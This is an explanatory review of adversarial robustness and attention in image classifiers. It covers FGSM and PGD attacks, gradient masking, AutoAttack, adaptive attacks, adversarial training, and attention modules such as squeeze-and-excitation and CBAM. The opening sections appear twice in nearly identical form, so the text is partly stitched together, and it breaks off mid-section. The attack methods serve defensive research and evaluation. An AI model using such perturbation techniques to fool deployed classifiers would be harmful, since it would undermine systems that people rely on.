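# Clean-image accuracy and adversarial robustness in attention-based image classifiers

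## What do clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and attention mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "wallet" or "beaver". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. Many classifiers also contain attention, a mechanism that lets some parts of the picture affect the choice of label more than others.

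These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that look the same to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed every colour value up or down by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The change was invisible, but GoogLeNet gave the new picture a different label. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed on purpose, within a small limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong.

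According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a change too small to see at any one pixel can matter because its effects add up across the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier's score for a label were a weighted sum of those numbers, and that every weight had size m. An attacker who moved each number by 1/255 in whichever direction lowers the score would lower it by about 590m in total. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 1.5m, because most of it would cancel out. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same explanation to apply.

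### Two accuracies and a budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so a clean accuracy of 87.3% means 8,730 correct labels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated perturbation budget. An image that the classifier gets wrong before the attack also counts as wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

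The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Usually it limits the change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to fit this scale. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker shift the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to 8 levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are conventions, meant to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. A robust accuracy means very little without its budget, since an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

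Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack failed to find. The reliability of a robustness figure therefore depends on how thoroughly the attack searches.

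### One step or many

Most attacks use the same loss that the network was trained to reduce. This loss, L(θ, x, y), is high when a network with weights θ gives little probability to the correct label y for the image x. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it. Both use the gradient of the loss to choose these changes. The attacker's gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how quickly the loss would rise with a slight increase in each pixel value.

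The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this method is designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. The gradient describes how the loss changes very close to the original image, so it may no longer be accurate after a full step.

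Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips any pixel value outside the budget to the budget's nearest edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times.

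The choice of attack makes a large difference to measured robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points compared with 20-step PGD.

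Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Robust accuracy therefore tends to be higher against attacks with randomly chosen targets than against untargeted attacks, even at the same budget.

### When the gradient misleads

More steps help an attack only if the gradient points in a useful direction. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the name gradient masking for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients while adversarial examples still exist. One of its experiments used networks with defensive distillation, a training method meant to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes. FGSM did poorly with the defended network's own gradients. But FGSM examples built on a separate, undefended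 substitute network fooled the defended one, which means the defence had hidden the useful gradients without removing the network's weaknesses.

Masking can happen by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year relied on it. Some used operations with no proper gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so much computation together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues used attacks suited to each case and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

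They also listed five symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random guessing turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

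*Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the last symptom. Under an FGSM attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier with attention had an accuracy of 0.37% at a budget of 0.05 but 6.85% at 0.3. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. I think the most likely explanation is that FGSM's single step overshoots at 0.3, where it moves each value by about 76 levels out of 255. PGD at a budget of 0.2 reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0% within five iterations.

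## What do clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and attention mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "wallet" or "beaver". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Many classifiers also use attention, a mechanism that lets some parts of the picture affect the choice of label more than others.

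These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still misclassify altered copies that look the same to a person. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly. It came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed its colour values up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The difference was too small to see, but GoogLeNet gave the new picture a different label. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a small limit, to make a classifier get it wrong.

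Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change can matter because its effects add up across the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score for a label were a plain weighted sum of those numbers, and every weight had size m. An attacker who moves each number by 1/255, too little to see at any one pixel, in whichever direction lowers the score would lower it by about 590m in total. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out and typically shift the score by about 1.5m. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same explanation to apply.

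### Two accuracies and a budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so a clean accuracy of 87.3% means the classifier labels 8,730 of them correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack also count as wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

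The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually limits the change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to fit that scale. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore allows a shift of up to 8 levels in the red, green and blue value of every pixel, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are conventions, meant to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. A robust accuracy means very little without its budget, since an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

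Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist.

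### One step or many

Most attacks adapt the method used to train the network. Training relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives little probability to the correct label y for the image x. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The attacker chooses these changes using the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

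The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed for speed and that its perturbation may not be the best one. The gradient describes how the loss changes very close to the original image, so it may be inaccurate over a full step of size ε.

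Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times.

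A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points relative to 20-step PGD.

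Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Robust accuracy therefore tends to be higher against attacks with randomly chosen targets than against untargeted attacks with the same budget.

### When the gradient misleads

More attack steps help only if the gradient points in a useful direction. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients while adversarial examples still exist. One experiment tested networks with defensive distillation, a training method that makes a classifier less sensitive to tiny changes. FGSM did poorly when it used the defended network's own gradients. But FGSM examples built on a separate, undefended substitute network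 fooled the defended one, which showed that the defence had hidden the directions leading to adversarial examples without removing the examples.

Masking can happen by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Some used operations with no proper gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so much computation together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Using attacks suited to each case, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

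They also listed five symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

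*Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the last symptom. It used FGSM to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier with attention, whose accuracy was 0.37% at a budget of 0.05 and 6.85% at 0.3. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation within the smaller budget also lies within the larger one. The most likely cause is the attack, since a single step of 0.3 moves each value by about 76 levels out of 255 and probably overshoots. PGD at a budget of 0.2 reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0% within five iterations.

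However, a defence that shows none of these symptoms may still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that checking for the five symptoms misses some cases of masking, so it is not a conclusive test.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Even standard PGD can fail because of rounding. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change their ranking, so the network gives the same labels. But the probability of the top label rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) rounds to 0, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,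 found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Write z for the list of scores, y for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Multiplying every score by a thousand also multiplies the numerator and denominator by a thousand, so the loss doesn't change.

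AutoAttack, built by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the loss above. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients, so it is a useful check on gradient masking. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

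Croce and Hein ran this on 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random components, and found that 13 had a robust accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure. The most striking network had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and to 0% under the version with the new loss. Researchers who used only the first attack could have reported a defence that achieved robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

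AutoAttack is the same for every network, which makes it useful for comparing networks but limits it, because it isn't tailored to any particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, even though nearly all of them had already included some adaptive evaluation.

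Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-Winners-Take-All shows the extra work involved. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues saw the loss fluctuating during ordinary PGD, plotted it around some test images, and found many small plateaus. They then averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to estimate the overall slope. For a network that combined the defence with adversarial training, the attack reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

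Low robust accuracy is strong evidence that a classifier is vulnerable, because the attack has found adversarial examples, but the strength of high robust accuracy as evidence of robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searched for them.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

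$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, δ is a perturbation, and the condition under "max" keeps each of its entries within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given image and the current network. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the training data, and 𝔼 denotes that average. If the worst-case loss is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label.

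Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so for each batch of images, training runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, FGSM training could produce a network that fitted the narrow set of perturbations FGSM generates and had no resistance to PGD.

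Robustness also depends on the size of the network. A boundary that stays clear of the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, though the same networks could learn to classify unperturbed images.

Athalye and colleagues tested adversarial training and found that its claims held. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points below the reported robust accuracy. But robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the gap as still substantial.

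### Attention as a weighted average

An image classifier computes features at many positions in the image and has to combine them into a single decision. A standard residual network (ResNet), a common type of convolutional network, ends with a grid of features, often 7 by 7, and averages them with equal weight on each position. Attention replaces the equal weights with weights computed from the image.

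Suppose the image has n regions, region i has a feature vector vᵢ (a list of numbers that describes its content), and some part of the network has given it a relevance score sᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the features:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged.

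Suppose an image has four regions with scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the object is in the first. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.39. The object region gets a weight of 7.39/10.39, or about 0.71, and each of the others gets about 0.10. Plain averaging would give every region 0.25. If a feature has the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, its value is about 0.71 after attention and 0.25 after plain averaging. The ratio between these two values grows with more background regions, provided the scores are right.

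Attention scores are usually computed by comparing a query with keys. The query is a vector that represents what to look for. Each position has a key, which is compared with the query, and a value, which holds the features to pass on. A position's score is the inner product of the query and its key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), so the score is high when the key points in a similar direction to the query.

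A vision transformer (ViT) applies this everywhere at once. It cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector, its token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 gives 196 of them. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v, and the new content of token i is

$$z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

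where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. This is self-attention: every patch has its own query and its own set of weights over all the patches. The weights laid out over the positions of the image make up an attention map.

Queries can also come from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019), the recurrent network produces new queries at each step, so the model attends to the same image several times before it gives a label.

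A classifier that concentrates on the object is not necessarily harder to fool. Perturbations in the background have little effect while the background's weights are low, but an attacker can raise those weights because the scores depend on the pixels, which the attacker can change within the budget. In the four-region example, if a perturbation raises the score of one background region from 0 to 4, that region's weight becomes 0.85 and the object's weight drops from 0.71 to 0.12. Whether a small budget is enough for that depends on the network.

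It does seem to happen in practice. Zoran and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet and their attention model, then perturbed a picture of a wallet to make each model classify it as a beaver. Both attacks succeeded. The perturbation against the ResNet had no visible structure, while the one against the attention model contained a recognisable beaver's head. They report that some attacks on their model work by drawing attention away from the main object.

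Two questions remain. The first is whether attention raises accuracy on clean images and, if so, whether this is because the classifier finds the object. The second is whether a classifier with attention gives up less clean accuracy than one without it to reach the same robust accuracy, when both are tested at the same perturbation budget with attacks strong enough to give reliable results.

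## How do attention mechanisms select parts of an image, and what do they add to clean accuracy?

A convolutional network stores an image's features as a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one learned feature, such as a texture or a type of edge, and each cell gives the strength of that feature at one position. Attention can therefore put weights on positions, on channels or on both. Only position weights can localise an object directly, because they can differ between the object and its surroundings, while a channel weight multiplies the whole grid by one number.

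Channel weights can favour the object indirectly. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, a low weight on a channel that responds to grass mostly reduces values in the background, even though no region has been selected. Squeeze-and-excitation weights only channels, so it can favour the object only in this way. Recurrent glimpse models, vision transformers and token selection weight positions, as does a method that compares each position with a summary of the whole image. Residual attention networks and the module CBAM weight both positions and channels.

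A fair test of attention keeps everything else the same, including the number of parameters (the values set by training), the amount of computation, and the training recipe, which covers the length of training and the random changes made to training images. Few comparisons control for all of these. Most of the papers report error, which is 100% minus clean accuracy.

### Glimpses

The most literal way to select part of an image is to crop it. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built a classifier that receives an image only as a series of crops, or glimpses. They had two reasons. A convolutional network's computation grows with the number of pixels, whereas the cost of a glimpse doesn't depend on the size of the image. A classifier that centres its crop on the object can also ignore clutter elsewhere. At each step, the model does the following:

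1. It cuts several square patches around the current location. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, and the model shrinks them all to the size of the smallest, so the centre is sharp and the surroundings are blurred.
2. A small network turns the patches and their coordinates into a vector.
3. A recurrent network combines this vector with its memory of earlier glimpses.
4. Another network uses the updated memory to propose the next location, and the model picks a random point near it.

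The first location is random, and the model gives a label after the last glimpse.

Ordinary training can't improve the choice of location, because the gradient doesn't pass through the random choice of a crop. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the location network with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that makes choices more likely when they lead to a reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t^n \mid s_t^n)\,\big(R^n - b_t^n\big)$$

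Here J is the expected reward, N is the number of trial runs, and π is the probability of choosing location l after the earlier glimpses s. The reward R is 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise, and b is the model's predicted reward. If b is 0.7, a correct label gives R − b = 0.3, and the update makes the chosen locations more likely. A wrong label gives −0.7 and makes them less likely. The rest of the model learns from the usual classification loss.

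On ordinary MNIST digits, one random glimpse of 8 by 8 pixels gave a clean accuracy of 57.15%. Six glimpses gave 98.71%, about the same as the 98.65% that a plain network achieved with the whole image.

The glimpse model had a clearer advantage on cluttered images. Mnih and colleagues placed each digit at a random point on a blank 60-by-60-pixel canvas, where a small convolutional network reached 97.69% accuracy and the glimpse model about 98.1%. When they added four fragments of other digits, the convolutional network reached 92.17% and the glimpse model 94.77%. With eight fragments on a 100-by-100-pixel canvas, the convolutional network reached 83.49% and the glimpse model 89.17%. The glimpse model made about a fifth fewer errors than the convolutional network without clutter and about a third fewer with clutter, which fits the idea that it gains accuracy by ignoring distractions.

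These networks had roughly equal numbers of parameters, and all learned by the same basic method, with settings chosen by random search. But the baseline was weak, with only one convolutional layer. To keep its parameter count constant on the larger canvas, Mnih and colleagues also had to cut its next layer from 256 units to 86, which may explain part of the wider gap.

The glimpses also mostly lowered the resolution of the background rather than removing it. On the canvas of 60 by 60 pixels, the three patches were 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, so the widest could cover 64% of the image. Eight such glimpses contain 3,456 numbers, nearly as many as the image's 3,600 pixels.

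Later glimpse models did better on similar tasks. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (2014) added a context network and tested the model on pairs of digits in a noisy image. With four glimpses, the version with the context network clearly outperformed the others. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) reports less than half the error of earlier models on cluttered digit images of 100 by 100 pixels. However, its model processed each glimpse with six convolutional layers, while Mnih and colleagues had used only fully connected ones, so the lower error may not be due only to better selection. All these results come from handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about photographs.

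### Channel weights

Squeeze-and-excitation has much better evidence on photographs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, started from a limitation of convolution: each filter sees only a small neighbourhood, so it can't use information from the rest of the image. Their module summarises each channel over the whole image and uses the summaries to decide how strongly each channel should count:

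$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_c(i,j), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\delta(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{u}_c = s_c\,u_c$$

The "squeeze" averages channel u_c over its H by W positions to give one number, z_c. The "excitation" passes the list of averages through two small layers, W₁ and W₂. The function δ sets negative values to zero, and the sigmoid, σ, turns each output into a weight between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies every value in each channel by that channel's weight. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid over a softmax so that several channels could have high weights at once. With a softmax, raising one weight would lower the others.

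The baselines were retrained with the same recipe as the networks with the module. On ImageNet, adding the module raised the accuracy of the 50-layer ResNet-50 from 75.20% to 76.71%, with about 10% more parameters but only 0.26% more computation. This was close to the 76.83% of a plain ResNet-101, which needs about twice the computation. Gains on other networks ranged from 0.48 points on ResNeXt-101, a large and already accurate network, to 3.1 points on MobileNet, a small network for phones.

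Changing the training procedure can improve accuracy as much as adding an attention module. In a second set of experiments, Hu and colleagues trained for about 300 passes through the data instead of 100 and changed several other settings. The plain ResNet-50 then reached 76.70%, almost the same accuracy as the network with squeeze-and-excitation after the shorter training. Adding the module under the longer training raised accuracy to 77.72%, a gain of 1.02 points, compared with 1.51 under the shorter training. If only the attention network had received the longer training, the module's apparent gain would have been more than twice the 1.02 points.

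Extra parameters explain part of the remaining gain. Hu and colleagues built a control that kept the same number of parameters but removed the averaging step, so each position got its own channel weights from the features at that position. This control reached 77.07%, 0.37 points above the plain network. It gained less than the module that applied the same weights everywhere, even though it used about 10% more computation. Information about the whole image apparently helped more than varying the weights by position.

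Hu and colleagues compared the module's average channel weights for images of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The weights were nearly the same for all four classes in early layers but differed strongly in later ones. Near the end of the network, many weights were close to 1, which leaves the features nearly unchanged. Removing the modules from that last stage reduced accuracy only slightly and cut the increase in parameters from about 10% to 4%.

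### Masks over positions and channels

Residual attention networks give every position in every channel its own weight. In the design of Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, each module has two branches. The trunk computes features F in the ordinary way. The mask branch repeatedly shrinks the feature grid to gather information from a wide area, then enlarges it to its original size and outputs a mask M with values between 0 and 1. The module combines the two:

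$$H_{i,c}(x) = \big(1 + M_{i,c}(x)\big)\,F_{i,c}(x)$$

where i is the position and c the channel. Wang and colleagues argued that different features need different masks. In a picture of a hot-air balloon, for example, one mask can reduce the response to blue sky while another highlights the bottom of the balloon.

The 1 in the formula keeps the modules from shrinking the features. If each module multiplied features by M alone, four modules in a row with mask values of 0.5 would leave one sixteenth of the original signal. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the deepest network in the comparison reached 92.82% accuracy without the 1 and 95.69% with it.

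But adding the 1 also weakens the selection. The multiplier now lies between 1 and 2, so no mask can remove a region, and a single module can at most double the object's features relative to the background's. Several modules in a row can compound this effect.

Wang and colleagues restricted the mask in two ways to compare attention to positions with attention to channels. On CIFAR-10, a network with unrestricted masks reached 94.48% accuracy, one with channel attention 93.76%, and one with spatial attention, which weighs positions, 93.67%. The unrestricted mask has a real lead, but the other two differ by only nine of the 10,000 test images, too few to rank them.

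Wang and colleagues' comparison with networks without attention is less controlled, because they used other published designs instead of removing the masks from their own. On ImageNet, their Attention-56 reached 78.24% accuracy, against 77.84% for a ResNet-152 with nearly twice the parameters and computation. This is good evidence that the whole design is efficient, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the masks.

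Results on CIFAR suggest that gains of this size may not require weights on positions. The published ResNet-164 has a clean accuracy of 94.54% on CIFAR-10 and 75.67% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Wang and colleagues' Attention-92, which has slightly more parameters, reached 95.01% and 78.29%. Hu and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation, which weights only channels, to ResNet-164 and reached 95.61% and 78.69%. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the ranking is tentative.

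CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, allows a more direct test because it applies channel weights and position weights one after the other. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, wanted the channel weights to select "what" matters and the position weights to select "where". For a stack of features F, the module computes

$$F' = M_c(F)\otimes F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F')\otimes F'$$

$$M_c(F) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(F)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{MaxPool}(F))\big)$$

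$$M_s(F') = \sigma\big(f^{7\times7}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(F');\,\mathrm{MaxPool}(F')])\big)$$

where ⊗ multiplies matching entries. The channel part, M_c, resembles squeeze-and-excitation but uses each channel's maximum as well as its average. The maximum preserves a strong response at one small spot, which an average over the whole image would dilute. MLP is a small network that processes both summaries. The spatial part, M_s, takes the average and the maximum across channels at each position, which gives two grids, and a 7 by 7 filter turns them into one map of weights. Every channel shares that map, unlike in Wang and colleagues' design.

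Woo and colleagues retrained all the networks on ImageNet under one protocol. These are the clean accuracies for a selection of them:

| Network | Without attention | With squeeze-and-excitation | With CBAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 70.40% | 70.59% | 70.73% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.44% | 76.86% | 77.34% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.62% | 77.65% | 78.49% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.15% | 78.09% | 78.08% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 78.46% | 78.83% | 78.93% |
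| MobileNet | 68.61% | 70.03% | 70.99% |

CBAM and squeeze-and-excitation have almost the same number of parameters and use almost the same computation in each row, so the last two columns can be compared fairly. Both add parameters to the plain network, about 10% for ResNet-50, but very little computation.

CBAM's advantage over squeeze-and-excitation comes mainly from its channel weights rather than its spatial map. On ResNet-50, the channel weights alone reached 77.20% accuracy, 1.76 points above the plain network. Adding the spatial map raised accuracy to 77.34%, a further gain of 0.14 points, or 70 of the 50,000 validation images. Two other ways of computing the map, which replaced the average and maximum with a learned combination of channels, gave lower accuracy than the channel weights alone.

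One explanation is that the spatial part computes each weight from too small an area of the image. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, notes that this may be a weakness of CBAM. But when Woo and colleagues widened CBAM's spatial filter from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, accuracy rose by only 0.02 points. Their comparison doesn't rule out that a much wider area would help.

Attention also fails to improve clean accuracy on some datasets. When Agrawal and colleagues added CBAM to a ResNet-50 for their comparison of attacks, clean accuracy fell from 83.03% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 75.69% on CIFAR-100. It rose from 89.89% to 92.73% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Their CIFAR-10 networks scored far below the published ResNet-164, which reached 94.54%, so the training recipe may have affected the result more than the module did.

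### Scoring positions against the whole image

Squeeze-and-excitation uses a summary of the whole image to weigh channels. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn To Pay Attention*, set out to use such a summary to weigh positions. Their network computes a vector g for the whole image near its last layer and compares it with the local feature vector ℓᵢ at each position of an earlier layer. They tried two ways of computing the score:

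$$c_i = \langle \ell_i,\, g\rangle \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_i = \langle u,\, \ell_i + g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and u is a learned vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the final classifier uses only the weighted average of the local features, in place of g. Jetley and colleagues expected this to make the network amplify relevant regions and suppress confusing ones. This method can select regions much more sharply than a residual attention mask because a softmax weight can be close to zero.

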